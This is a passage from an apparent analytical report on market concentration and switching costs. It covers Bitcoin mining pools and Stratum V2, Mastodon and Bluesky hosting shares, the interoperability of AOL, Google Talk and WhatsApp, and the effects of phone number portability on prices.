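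Their data from 2012 to 2018 fit this prediction loosely. A pool ten times as large as another charged about 0.4 percentage points more on average and grew about 7% less in the following month. The growth result was not statistically significant for 2017–2018. It may also be partly an artefact of measuring size by blocks found, since a pool that had a lucky month would look larger than it was and then seem to shrink. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanical link of this general kind may affect the result.

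Later figures support only part of the argument. No pool has dominated as GHash.io briefly did in July 2014, when it passed 51%. b10c's highest estimate for recent years is about 40%, for AntPool and its suspected partners in 2023 and early 2024. But the top five pools' share rose from 69% in 2018 to 81% in October 2026. Foundry reached about 17% after a year of operation and grew to 30% by January 2023 without slowing down. It has stayed fairly close to that level since.

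The theory could still fit this if large pools now have more than their share of passive members. Cong and colleagues' growth prediction requires that they don't, and the older data showed no clear pattern either way. Foundry's ties to hosting companies and AntPool's to Bitmain could have changed that. Pay-per-share contracts also weaken the case for multi-homing, because they already give a member a steady income from one pool, and spreading machines over several small pools doesn't make it any steadier. The 2019 paper seems right that sharing risk doesn't have to produce a monopoly, but it overestimated how dispersed pools would remain.

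### Letting members choose their own blocks

If concentration is hard to prevent, another option is to reduce the power it gives pool operators. Miners and pools have mostly communicated through Stratum V1, a protocol from 2012. Spark's *Stratum V2* explains that under V1 the pool operator chooses the payments, builds the block template and sends it to members, whose machines only guess. A few operators can therefore decide which payments enter most blocks, even if thousands of people own the machines.

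Stratum V2, which the pool company Braiins proposed in 2020, lets a member build the template instead. The member runs a full node, selects the payments and tells the pool which template it is using. The pool still evens out members' income by paying for near misses. The pool OCEAN uses a separate protocol, DATUM, that gives members a similar choice.

Large pools have shown interest in V2 but have been slow to use it. In May 2026, Foundry, AntPool, F2Pool and SpiderPool joined the group that maintains the protocol, as Bitcoin Magazine's *ANTPOOL, Block Inc, F2Pool, Foundry, Spiderpool, MARA Foundation & DMND Join Stratum* reported. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* says the new members have about 75% of the hash rate combined, but that only Braiins and the much smaller DMND ran V2 in production as of mid-2026. In late November, Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* said that the vast majority of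 hash rate still used V1. Braiins sells V2 services and stands to gain from the upgrade, but its account agrees with Spark's.

OCEAN and Braiins together had about 4% of the hash rate in October. The share whose owners choose which payments go into their blocks is probably smaller, since a pool can offer Stratum V2 while its members continue to accept the pool's templates. Braiins was also on b10c's 2025 list of pools that appeared to relay AntPool's templates.

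Coin Insider's *Mining Pools Controlling 75% of Bitcoin Hashrate Join Stratum V2 Working Group* points out that full adoption of Stratum V2 would not change the pools' shares of hashrate. It would decentralize control without increasing the number of large operators. Members would also still depend on the operator to pay them. *SV2 Extensions for Payout Verification and Job Size at Scale* (NexusPool by SH, 2026) notes that standard V2 gives members no way to check, before a pool finds a block, how it will divide the reward.

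Miners who choose which payments go into a block must also run a full node, which is extra work for little or no extra income. This is a serious obstacle because miners have usually taken the easier option. Bitcoin's rules gave large pools no privileges, and members could leave at any time, but the promise of steadier income for little effort brought almost the whole network into pools in less than five years.

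## Mastodon and Bluesky, social networks designed to be decentralized

Anyone may run a mail server or mine Bitcoin alone, but few people do. Mastodon and Bluesky were also designed so that no single company would control them. Mastodon has thousands of independent servers, and users who change servers can keep their followers. Bluesky users who change providers can keep both their followers and their posts. Still, by late 2026, one server had about 39% of Mastodon's active users, and one company hosted about 99% of Bluesky accounts.

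### How Mastodon's servers connect

Mastodon, released in 2016, is free software for running a social network much like Twitter (now X). Anyone can install it on a server and let other people open accounts there. Suppose Ana has an account at garden.example and wants to follow Ben, whose account is at trains.example.

1. Ana clicks "follow", and her server sends the request to Ben's server.
2. Ben's server adds Ana to his list of followers.
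3. When Ben writes a post, his server sends a copy to every server where he has followers.
4. Ana's server stores the copy and shows it in her timeline.

The servers exchange these messages through ActivityPub, an open protocol that photo-sharing, video and forum programs also use. People call the network of connected servers the fediverse. Ana doesn't need a second account to follow Ben, so the direct network effect of being on his server should be close to zero. The choice of server still matters somewhat because each server has a local timeline showing everything its users post, and its administrator decides what they may post and which other servers to block.

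If Ana wants to move, she opens an account on another server and links the two. Her old server then signals her followers' servers to follow the new account instead, and she can upload a list of the people she follows. Her posts stay at the old address. This is almost the reverse of leaving Gmail, where users keep their messages but lose their address. The move works only while the old server is running, so if it shuts down without warning, Ana loses her followers as well as her posts.

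### Crowding on large servers

Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, studied 4,328 servers from April 2017 to July 2018, using data from a monitoring service that contacted each one every five minutes. The largest 5% of servers had 90.6% of the users. (The paper's introduction puts almost half of users on the largest 10%, which is inconsistent with this.)

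A larger wave of users joined Mastodon in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. In *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023), Bin Zia, He and colleagues searched tweets and Twitter profiles for Mastodon addresses and found 136,009 people with accounts on 2,879 servers. About 96% of them were on the largest quarter of those servers.

Both results show that servers differ greatly in size, but they don't show that users had few providers to choose from. Five percent of 4,328 is about 216 servers, and a quarter of 2,879 is about 720. The largest server's share is more informative. The organisation behind Mastodon runs that server, mastodon.social. On 10 September 2026, mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* listed 3,392,004 accounts there, with 263,283 active in the previous month. In October, FediDB's *Fediverse Software* listed 8.56 million accounts and 672,000 monthly active users on all 8,699 Mastodon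 servers. This gives mastodon.social about 40% of accounts and 39% of active users.

A share of 39% adds about 1,540 points to the HHI, so Mastodon is at least moderately concentrated by the US authorities' standard. But people on other fediverse programs can follow Mastodon users. FediDB counts 1.3 million active users in the whole fediverse, and mastodon.social has about 20% of them, which adds about 410 points.

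Some users change servers after joining Mastodon. Bin Zia and colleagues found that 4.09% of the people in their sample had done so, nearly all of them in the weeks after Musk's takeover of Twitter. They typically left general servers such as mastodon.social for servers about a particular subject, such as history or AI research.

They also seem to have moved to be with people they knew. Among the people each switcher followed on Twitter who had also come to Mastodon, an average of 47% joined the switcher's new server at some point, most of them before the switcher, compared with 11% who joined the old one. This could be a network effect that survived interoperability, perhaps because of the local timeline. It could also reflect a shared interest, since a historian who moves to a history server probably already follows other historians.

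### Bluesky's separate parts

A Mastodon server holds its users' identities, stores their posts, builds their timelines and enforces rules. Bluesky's AT Protocol divides this work into parts that different organisations can run:

- Identity: each account has a permanent identifier, and a public directory records which server currently holds its data.
- Data: a personal data server stores the account's posts, likes and follows.
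- Relay: a relay collects new activity from all the data servers and passes it on as a single stream.
- App: an app uses this stream to build timelines, search results and reply counts.
- Moderation: separate services label posts, and users choose which services to subscribe to.

To change host, a user copies their data to a new data server and updates the directory entry to point there. Followers don't have to do anything, because they follow the permanent identifier. Email users can do something similar if they pay a yearly fee for their own domain, but Bluesky gives every user this ability without that fee. Users can also change apps while keeping their identity and content (*Open Platform Field Experiments*, 2026).

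The protocol's designers did not expect this to spread users evenly. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) predicted that most people would use a shared data server run by a professional host, either Bluesky or another company. It called the choice of host "fairly inconsequential" compared with choosing a Mastodon server, because users don't normally see the host's name and other services do most of the moderation. Bluesky's design mainly aims at the third meaning of "decentralized", the ability to leave.

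### Who hosts Bluesky accounts

In September 2026, Relays, an app for reading Bluesky, published figures from the register of data servers on one of Bluesky's own relays. Of the 6,156 servers listed, 6,067 did not belong to Bluesky, and these held 552,880 accounts. bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics* put the total at 47,989,289 accounts on 1 December. Independent hosts therefore have a little over 1% of accounts, and Bluesky's share gives an HHI above 9,700, close to a monopoly.

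Even 1% probably overstates how many people use independent hosts. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds*, which tracks the public directory, shows more than 100,000 identities at a bridge that copies fediverse accounts into Bluesky. The nine independent hosts that Sifa names had about 129,000 accounts on 7 September, or 0.3% of bskycheck's total. Sifa's count also includes 43.5 million identities that it mostly attributes to mass-registration spam, so its figure of 61.4% for Bluesky's share is misleadingly low.

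Sifa also records how many accounts have moved between hosts. By September 2026, 21,853 accounts had left Bluesky's servers, about one in 2,200 of Bluesky's accounts, and 296 had moved to them. The table shows three of the hosts that gained accounts from moves.

| Host | Accounts | Net gain from moves | Gain as a share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksky | 41,992 | 3,594 | 9% |
| Eurosky | 31,529 | 14,590 | 46% |
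| Northsky | 1,196 | 1,029 | 86% |

Blacksky reserves its main data server for Black users, Eurosky is part of a Dutch non-profit, and Northsky is a Canadian cooperative for marginalised people. Most of Blacksky's accounts started on Blacksky, which fits Klemperer's point about smaller rivals and first-time users.

### What independent hosting costs

A data server for a few people is cheap to run. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* says that a rented virtual machine or even a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) is enough, no matter how many followers those people have.

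Sources disagree more about relays. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) says they need substantial computing resources because they have to crawl the entire network. But *Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026) describes a 2025 protocol change that made them much cheaper to run. Relays used to store a copy of every account's data to check new posts against it. They can now check posts without the copy and keep only recent activity. Fig's account is more convincing because fig runs several relays and explains what changed. By 2025 there were several public relays, including one that Blacksky built, and the newsletter *Bluesky Report* said that the first people were using Bluesky without any of the company's infrastructure.

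With cheaper relays, nobody may have a copy of an account's data if its host disappears. To fix this, fig is building Hubble, a mirror of all the network's public data. Bluesky gave fig $20,000 to develop it and run it for a year. Hubble won't store images and videos, which fig says take up orders of magnitude more space than everything else. It also can't copy private data, such as bookmarks and lists of muted accounts. A mirror like this wouldn't help users of personal AI agents much, because most of what an agent remembers about its user is private.

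### Why users cluster

Most newcomers to either network probably accept the default host. When people left Twitter in late 2022, Mastodon made what it calls a "strategic decision" to send new sign-ups directly to mastodon.social, to reduce the mental effort for new users and give them a stable start (Mastodon, 2026). The *Bluesky 2025 Transparency Report* describes the company as the network's "largest host of accounts and default port of entry".

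Choosing a Mastodon server takes effort. Newcomers have to compare rules and communities before they know what they want, and they may not be able to join the server they choose. Raman and colleagues found that 52% of servers required an invitation. These servers averaged 87 users, compared with 613 for servers open to everyone. Bluesky largely avoids this problem because the choice of host makes little difference, but that also gives users less reason to look for another host.

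A small server may also close. In Raman and colleagues' data, 21.3% of servers went offline during the 15 months and never came back. Users lose their posts when this happens, so they have good reason to prefer a server that looks permanent. But if they choose large servers for this reason, an outage at one of them affects more people. Raman and colleagues also calculated that failures at ten servers could remove almost 63% of all posts.

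Volunteers run most fediverse servers, and they can face urgent work at any time. In October 2026, a security flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, led the server Bonn.social to shut down temporarily (Hof, 2026, *Fediverse Report*). Another server, TechHub, had to deal with spam from many hacked accounts, which it could not simply ban because they belonged to real users. Bluesky says it had moderators working around the clock throughout 2025. User reports rose by more than 50% that year, according to *Bluesky*, heise's news story on the company's transparency report.

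Large providers have an advantage here, as they do in spam filtering. The AT Protocol lets a small host leave most moderation to others, but the host still has to delete illegal content and keep its server secure.

### Does the possibility of leaving discipline a provider?

*How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (Lemmer-Webber, 2024) argued that Bluesky is centralized in practice. Lemmer-Webber helped write ActivityPub and so is not neutral, but the figures for 2026 still fit that description. Willison's (2024) summary, in *22nd November 2024*, was that many of the features Bluesky has and Mastodon lacks result from centralization. Bluesky is designed for participating services to keep a copy of the whole network, which was more than five terabytes in 2024, whereas a Mastodon server imports only the posts its users follow.

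Critics can also point out that a user who changes host still depends on Bluesky. Most readers use the company's own app, so a post that the app hides will reach few people, much like mail that Gmail rejects. Bluesky also still operates the identity directory, so it could refuse to record a user's move. Sifa reports that the company plans to transfer the directory to an independent organisation.

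Defenders care more about what would happen if the company behaved badly. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), a paper on an astronomy community that uses the protocol, says users could then take their data to new hosts and continue on a copy of the Bluesky app. If the company knows this, it has a reason to treat users well even while almost nobody leaves. A provider can make its service worse by about the switching cost s before users go elsewhere, so a low s protects them whatever the provider's market share. A minority who would leave can also protect everyone else if the company has to treat all users alike.

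This argument holds only if s is low when users need to leave. Moving is easiest while the old host cooperates. If it doesn't, fig explains, a user needs a backup of their data and a recovery key, which lets them change their directory entry without the host. They have to prepare both beforehand. In 2025, *Bluesky Report* noted that setting up a recovery key took technical knowledge and that accounts could not return after leaving Bluesky's servers. Sifa has recorded moves into Bluesky, which suggests that the company has since lifted or relaxed this rule. Tools such as PDS MOOver have also made the preparations easier.

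The small number of departures doesn't settle the question, since people may stay because they are satisfied or because they don't know they can leave. Mastodon users in Bin Zia and colleagues' sample changed server far more often than Bluesky users change host, even though they had to leave their posts behind. The sample was made up of people who advertised their Mastodon accounts on Twitter, so they were probably unusually keen users. But the difference also suggests that one reason few Bluesky users move is that a new host changes so little for them.

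A decision by Bluesky that many users disliked would provide better evidence. If the defenders are right, more users should move to other hosts soon afterwards, or the company should reverse the decision because it expects them to move. Researchers would also need to compare this with a closed network, since any company may reverse an unpopular decision if it fears that users will quit altogether.

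Some users have left, but none of these cases is a clear test:

- Eurosky gained 14,717 accounts from other hosts, the most of any host in Sifa's data. At least some of these users moved for political reasons. The Dutch institute Waag Futurelab, in *Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky*, cites digital autonomy and the growing power of large platforms. Bluesky could do little to win back someone who objects to its being a large American company.
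- Blacksky tells people that its web app avoids Bluesky's age verification and location restrictions, and that they can use it without moving their accounts. Users can therefore escape one of the company's policies by changing apps, and counts of hosts would miss this entirely.
- Bluesky's app had about 22.1 million monthly users in late 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to estimates in Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. The loss of 11.4 million users is about 500 times the number of accounts that ever left for another host. People who lost interest in Bluesky mostly stopped using it, as they could have done on any closed network.

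People who left Twitter for Mastodon in 2022 could not take their connections with them. Those studied by Bin Zia and colleagues had a median of 744 followers on Twitter but only 38 on Mastodon, although their Mastodon accounts were typically only five weeks old. On average, 6% of the people they followed on Twitter had also moved. Bluesky users keep their followers when they change hosts, so s should be much lower for them than it was for people who left Twitter.

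For now, the critics are right about who runs the network, but the defenders' claim about discipline is largely untested. Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Sifa publishes monthly figures on moves between hosts, so researchers could check whether moves rise after unpopular decisions. The directory also lists the keys that can change each account's entry, so they should be able to estimate how many users hold their own recovery key and could leave even if Bluesky tried to stop them.

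## Attempts to make messaging services interoperate

Mastodon and Bluesky were designed to let anyone connect their own server, but most instant-messaging services began by letting users write only to others on the same service. Connecting these services later has proved difficult. US regulators tried in 2001 through a condition on AOL's merger with Time Warner. Google voluntarily connected its chat service with others in 2006 and began to disconnect it in 2013. Since 2024, EU law has required WhatsApp to connect with rivals that ask, but by December 2026 its owner, Meta, had named only two partners, both small.

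### The condition on AOL's merger

In 2000 AOL was the largest internet provider in the United States and owned two popular messaging services, AIM and ICQ. They relied on what regulators called a names and presence database, which held users' names and recorded who was online. Citing privacy and security, AOL kept rivals out of this database, so people on other services could not message AOL's users.

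The FCC, the US communications regulator, worried about what would happen when AOL gained Time Warner's cable network and programming. It expected AOL to carry its lead in text messaging over to video calls and other services that needed fast connections. In January 2001 it approved the merger, but barred the new company from offering streaming video through its messaging services over its own broadband network until it did one of the following:

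- adopt a recognised standard for connecting its servers with those of other messaging services
- sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor, and with two more within 180 days
- show that circumstances had changed enough to make the condition unnecessary, which, if it relied on market share, meant showing that it had not been dominant for at least four months in a row

Only video would trigger the condition. The FCC chose it because AOL did not offer video yet, a new video service would be easy to recognise, and Time Warner's network would give AOL its greatest advantage in video. AOL could therefore keep its text network closed as long as it did not offer video, and the condition would expire after five years anyway.

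AOL never connected with a competitor to meet the condition. In April 2003 it asked the FCC to lift the condition, arguing that the market had changed. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) put AOL's share of users at 75.3% in March 2000, 61.5% in December 2000 and 58.5% in February 2003. By then Microsoft had about 22% and Yahoo 19%. The FCC concluded that the market was not tipping towards AOL and lifted the condition that summer. Two commissioners dissented, partly because AOL still had more users than all its rivals combined.

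The condition can't have caused most of AOL's decline, because AOL lost almost 14 percentage points in the nine months before the FCC imposed it and only three in the two years after. Even the later drop is uncertain, since the company that supplied the figures changed its method in October 2002. The market remained highly concentrated, with an HHI of about 4,300.

Multi-homing, or using more than one service, probably helped the rivals more. BellSouth, a telephone company that wanted to keep the condition, cited a survey in which 20% of AOL users also had another messaging service. It argued that AOL's refusal to connect had forced them to use both, and that counting them twice inflated the rivals' shares. The FCC replied that people who use several services are not locked in. Both arguments have some merit. A fifth of AOL's 51 million users is about 10 million people, enough for a rival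 to get started, but people could reach the other four-fifths only through AOL.

Michael Powell, the FCC's chairman, argued in a statement published with the FCC's order that the condition may have discouraged the deals it was meant to encourage. Microsoft and Yahoo already offered video chat, and a contract with either would have helped AOL enter that market. Microsoft and Yahoo had not connected with each other either. AOL and Microsoft had agreed in May 2003 to explore a link. Users could reach all three networks through Trillian, an independent program.

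In August 2003 AOL still had 60.2 million users, compared with Microsoft's 23.1 million and Yahoo's 19 million, according to BetaNews' *AOL Shakes Regulatory IM Shackles* (2003). AOL's messaging business later declined despite its large network and refusal to interoperate, and the company closed AIM in 2017.

### Google Talk and XMPP

Google launched Google Talk in August 2005 and opened it to other servers in January 2006. The service used XMPP, an open standard that works much like email. Each address names a user and a server, and servers pass messages directly to one another. A university or a small company could run its own server, and its users could chat with anyone on Google Talk.

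In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts, which was to replace Google Talk and did not connect with other servers. Google said that most of those who had accepted its offer to connect wanted to send its users chat spam, according to an Ars Technica report that the blog Jabbermania (2013) quoted. *Hangouts Won’t Hangout With Other Messaging Vendors* (2013) reported that Larry Page, Google's chief executive, objected that same week to companies "milking off" one another's openness. Microsoft had just connected its service to Google's without letting Google do the same in return.

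Google's withdrawal was gradual. People who stayed on the old Google Talk could still reach other servers, and Google let its users sign in with other XMPP programs. But for those who moved to Hangouts, contacts on other servers stopped appearing as available, and the EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that Google gave these users no notice. Some independent servers then cut the remaining link in May 2014, when they began refusing unencrypted connections between servers, the only kind Google Talk supported, according to the XMPP Standards Foundation's *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk* (2015).

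Other operators lost a good reason to run a server. In the mailing list discussion *Introducing Google Cloud Messaging XMPP Endpoint*, Thompson (2013) expected to have to maintain three chat services: Google's, Microsoft's and a local XMPP server. Jabbermania described an earlier hope of building a competitor to Gmail that worked with Google for both mail and chat, which now seemed impossible.

The main objection to the common claim that Google killed XMPP is that few people used independent servers anyway. Google's remark about spammers supports this, though Google had an interest in making the loss look small. A reader discussing *XMPP switches on mandatory encryption* (2014) also pointed out that people who wanted to reach Google users typically had a Google account too, and could sign in to both networks from one program. Without counts of people on independent servers, it is hard to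 say how small XMPP was.

But the two claims are compatible. The fewer people used independent servers, the more they depended on Google's users for people to talk to, and the less Google lost by disconnecting them. Gmail also receives enormous amounts of spam, but Google filters it instead of disconnecting other email providers, because an email service that couldn't receive outside mail would be almost useless.

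XMPP survived, and WhatsApp's protocol is based on it, but Google greatly reduced the number of people an independent server could reach. Thompson saw a possible benefit, because Google had been "sucking the oxygen out of open standards development".

### What EU law requires of WhatsApp

Google could leave because it had joined voluntarily, but Meta must interoperate under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that places duties on designated large platforms, called gatekeepers. The European Commission designated Meta as a gatekeeper for WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023. Article 7 requires Meta to connect either service, free of charge, with any messaging provider that operates or plans to operate in the EU and asks for it. Meta must publish its terms in advance and meet a reasonable request within three months.

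The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* gives these dates for WhatsApp:

| From | WhatsApp must support |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2024 | Text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people |
| 7 September 2025 | The same in group chats |
| 7 September 2027 | Voice and video calls |

Encryption makes messaging services harder to connect than email servers. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. If two apps encrypt messages differently, a server that translated between them would have to decrypt every message. Meta (2024) avoided this by having the other app follow WhatsApp's methods.

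1. Eva's app connects to WhatsApp's server. Her own provider supplies a digitally signed token to prove who she is.
2. Her app encrypts the message on her phone with the Signal Protocol, which WhatsApp also uses, or with a compatible method that her provider has shown to be equally secure.
3. WhatsApp's server passes the encrypted message to Marko's phone, which decrypts it.
4. If Eva sends a photo, her provider stores the encrypted file, and Marko's phone downloads it through a Meta server.

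Eva's app therefore connects directly to Meta's server, whereas an independent XMPP server connected to Google's on its users' behalf. Meta says its design is cheaper for small providers and lets it run many of the safety checks it runs on its own users. Meta also handles the information about who is writing to whom, even for people who chose another app. Meta has discussed letting providers put their own server in between. This would give them more control, but Meta would lose some of the technical signals it uses to detect spam, and the extra server would also see who is writing to whom.

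### Two small partners

The first connections came in November 2025, 20 months after Meta's duty to interoperate began. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named BirdyChat, a work messenger from Latvia, and Haiket, a voice app. BirdyChat opened fully across Europe in May 2026 and later changed its name to Balsio. The Commission dates both apps' launches to November 2025, but Meta's March compliance report (Meta, 2026) described Haiket as still in "advanced beta testing".

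Group chats followed on 4 December 2026, but only Balsio supported them at first (Stan, 2026, *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*). The launch came 15 months after the legal deadline, though Meta says its side was ready on time and it was waiting for its partners.

Both people have to opt in. A WhatsApp user must find the setting for third-party chats, turn it on and select the other app. Until then, messages from that app don't arrive. BirdyChat gave its users a ready-made message with instructions, which they had to send to their contacts some other way. Digitec, a Swiss retailer that also publishes technology articles, called the feature "largely useless" because every contact has to change the setting by hand, though it couldn't test the feature, which works only in the European Economic Area (EEA).

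The few usage figures come from Balsio, which says that about a third of its messages over the previous six months went to WhatsApp users, according to the Ukrainian news report *WhatsApp дозволив спілкуватися з користувачами інших месенджерів, але є обмеження* (InternetUA, 2026). More than 50,000 people had signed up before the May launch. If 50,000 people each sent 100 messages a day, they would send 5 million, or 0.005% of the 100 billion daily messages that Meta said its infrastructure handled in 2024. The connection clearly matters to Balsio's users, but it has barely affected WhatsApp's position. In a separate case about rival AI assistants, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had dominated consumer messaging in the EEA since at least January 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access*.

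In the share model, full interoperability would cancel WhatsApp's network effect, but an entrant that can reach only users who have opted in still faces most of it.

### Security, spam and missing features

Meta's main security objection is that it controls only one of the two apps. It can protect a message on its way to Eva's phone, but it can't guarantee what her app does with the message afterwards, so it doesn't make the same promise about these chats as about its own. This difference is real but smaller than it may seem, because the other app must meet the same encryption standard and a recipient who uses WhatsApp can also copy or leak a message. Marko does have to trust one more company's software, but he can decide whether to opt in.

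Mixed groups can also expose people's contact details. GeekRadar warns in *WhatsApp opens group chats to Balsio in Europe. Here’s what members share* (2026) that members can see one another's WhatsApp phone numbers and Balsio email addresses, even if they have never met. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the people who see the details are members of the group.

Google's experience suggests that spam is a serious concern. An open connection may also let someone whom a user has blocked on WhatsApp write to them from a different app, according to BetaNews' *WhatsApp will soon support third-party chats*. Meta's safety checks address part of the problem, and WhatsApp users can block or report people in mixed groups and choose who may add them. The opt-in is probably the strongest protection because spammers can't reach anyone who has left the setting off, but it also prevents honest newcomers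 from reaching those users.

Chats between the services also have fewer features than ordinary ones. According to GeekRadar, Balsio limits mixed groups to 20 people, and its users can receive voice notes there but not send them. They can't edit or delete messages in WhatsApp chats, or make calls. Some of these gaps come from the law's timetable, which doesn't require calls until 2027, and others from Balsio, whose desktop and web apps don't support WhatsApp chats. These chats may be enough for a small group that mainly needs to agree on times and share files, but a family that makes regular calls on WhatsApp would have to keep it.

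### Who needs the connection

People who already use several messaging apps have little reason to bother with interoperability. Someone with both WhatsApp and Signal can write to a WhatsApp contact in WhatsApp, where every feature works, including calls, and the contact doesn't have to change a setting. The second app is free and takes a minute to install. XMPP users who also had Google accounts were in a similar position in 2014.

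An established rival may not gain much either, because many of its users probably have WhatsApp already. It would also have to adapt its app to Meta's system and let Meta's servers handle some of its users' traffic. This could help explain why no major rival is among Meta's partners.

A new app has a harder problem, because multi-homing lets people try it but doesn't let them give up WhatsApp. Anyone who must keep WhatsApp for most of their contacts will probably use it for the rest too, so the new app will get little use. In Leiden University's *WhatsApp opens up to rival chat apps* (2026), Belle Beems, a scholar of European law, argues that connecting the services would make switching easier because people could still reach one another afterwards.

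Users of a new app also can't expect everyone they need to message to install it. GeekRadar gives the example of a film crew that plans a shoot in Balsio and hires a freelance sound engineer who uses WhatsApp. The engineer has little reason to install another messenger for one job, but could join the crew's group from WhatsApp. Balsio's figure of one message in three suggests that its users often need to reach people outside the app.

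The engineer would still have to find the setting first. WhatsApp could instead show a request when someone from another app first writes, and let the recipient accept or refuse it. Spammers could also send requests, so Meta would need to limit how many each outside account could make. But users would still decide who could write to them, and people on a new app would no longer have to persuade each contact to change a setting before messaging them.

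## Phone number portability and open banking

Number portability rules let customers keep their phone number when they change company. They are simpler than the EU's messaging rule, which has barely affected WhatsApp so far, and most studies have found that they lowered prices by at least a few percent. Open banking rules require banks to let other companies read a customer's account, or start payments from it, if the customer agrees. This is closer to what a personal AI agent needs, because the customer keeps the bank account and gives a program limited access to it. The UK has had open banking since 2018, while a similar American rule has stalled.

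### How a phone number moves

A phone number used to show which company should carry the call. In the late 1980s, each American long-distance company had its own prefixes for toll-free numbers, where the business pays for the call instead of the caller. Local telephone companies read the three digits after 800 and passed the call to the company that held that prefix. A florist who had printed an AT&T number in every catalogue lost that number by switching to MCI, a rival, much as someone leaving Gmail loses their gmail.com address.

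On 1 May 1993, local phone companies switched to a system that could route any toll-free number to any long-distance company. A florist could then keep its toll-free number when it changed long-distance companies, just as the owner of a domain can keep an email address when pointing the domain's MX record to a new email provider.

Mobile numbers came later. Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Mobile Number Portability in Hong Kong* describes the process that began there in March 1999:

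1. The customer applies to the new operator, for example in one of its shops.
2. The new operator sends the customer's details to the old operator, which verifies them.
3. The number starts working on the new network.

The customer never has to contact the old operator. In the UK, by contrast, customers had to ask their old operator for a code before they could move, which gave the operator a chance to stall or make a counter-offer. Since 2019 they have been able to get the code by text message.

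The speed of a transfer also affects how many customers keep their numbers. *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) cites research that found British mobile numbers at first took an average of 25 days to move. In the first two years, only 12% of residential customers who changed operator took their number with them. When the average fell to five days, that share rose to about 18%. Among businesses, it rose from about half to 80%.

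Lyons also compared up to 38 countries between 1999 and mid-2004. Prices fell and more customers left their operators where regulators required numbers to be moved within five days, but portability had no significant effect on either where the limit was longer. Countries with strict time limits may also have regulated operators more strictly in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole difference. But the British figures also suggest that speed matters, and a customer who might miss calls for several weeks has an obvious reason not to switch.

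### What happened to prices

Economists could not be sure beforehand that portability would lower prices, because switching costs also lead companies to offer new customers low prices, which might disappear once customers could leave easily. This was a real possibility for toll-free calls, because the market was growing fast and the FCC required companies to charge new and existing customers the same price.

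*Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (Viard, 2007) studied 219 contracts that AT&T filed for large business customers between February 1990 and October 1994. Some included toll-free service, and the rest, which covered only services that customers could always move, served as a control group. Toll-free prices fell after customers could keep their toll-free numbers when switching carriers, while prices in the control group did not change significantly. AT&T cut prices most on its largest contracts, whose holders had probably been the most locked in.

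AT&T included part of the price cut in contracts it issued after regulators had decided on portability but before customers could take their numbers elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence for the discipline that Bluesky's defenders hope for, in which a provider treats users better because they could leave, even if few do.

Several other studies looked at mobile phones. *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (Park, 2011) found that number portability, introduced in the United States in November 2003, saved customers $0.19 a month on the smallest plans and $10.29 on the largest. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) studied US mobile plans advertised from January 2003 to June 2004. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) used data from 47 operators in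 Europe. *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry* examined customers' bills in Chile, where a 2012 reform also let people leave without contract restrictions.

| Study | Setting | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|
| Viard | US toll-free calls, 1993 | about −14% |
| Park | US mobile plans, 2003 | −1% for the smallest plans, −5% for medium, −7% for the largest |
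| Chen and colleagues | US mobile plans, 2003 | −5.4% |
| Cho and colleagues | 15 EU countries, 1999–2006 | at least −4.15% |
| *Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing* | Chile, 2012 | −7.2% |

The American mobile results are less certain than Viard's. Every US market introduced portability at the same time, so Chen and colleagues had no unaffected market to compare with and had to separate the effect of portability from the general trend in prices. When they left out the first two months and the last month of their data, the estimated fall in prices shrank from 5.4% to 2.1%. The effect is easier to isolate in Europe because countries introduced portability at different times. Cho and colleagues put the benefit there at at least €2.15 per person per quarter, or about €880 million across the 15 countries.

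South Korea is a partial exception. One study that Lyons describes estimated that portability reduced switching costs there by more than 35%, but mobile fees kept falling by about 7% a year, with no obvious change when portability began.

### Lower prices without lower concentration

Portability can lower prices even if nobody switches. Suppose two phone companies have 70% and 30% of customers and both charge $40 a month, including $10 they can charge only because changing numbers is a nuisance. If portability reduces that $10 to $2, each company has to cut its price to about $32 to keep its customers. If both do, nobody has a reason to leave. Every customer saves about $8 a month, but the market shares and the HHI (5,800) don't change.

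Customers who switch may move to the largest company. In the share model, the switching cost s can keep people with a provider they would not choose again, but it does not affect which provider they like best. Removing it lets the market move towards the shares it would have if everyone chose again, which may be more or less equal than the current shares.

Chen and colleagues report that in the United States, the largest carrier's share rose in 15 cities and fell in ten between 2003 and 2004. The shares come from a household survey, so some of the smaller changes are probably noise. Service quality seems to explain part of the pattern. AT&T had the worst service ratings and lost 4.2 percentage points on average, about a fifth of its customers. Verizon had the best ratings and gained 1.3 points, even though the two companies cut their prices by almost the same percentage. The largest carrier's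 share fell in all four cities where AT&T had been the largest.

Large carriers also had more customers to lose, and tended to cut prices further. In Dallas, the market leader, Cingular, lowered its average advertised price by about 10%, while the two smallest carriers raised theirs. Cingular's share then rose from 35.2% to 41.7%.

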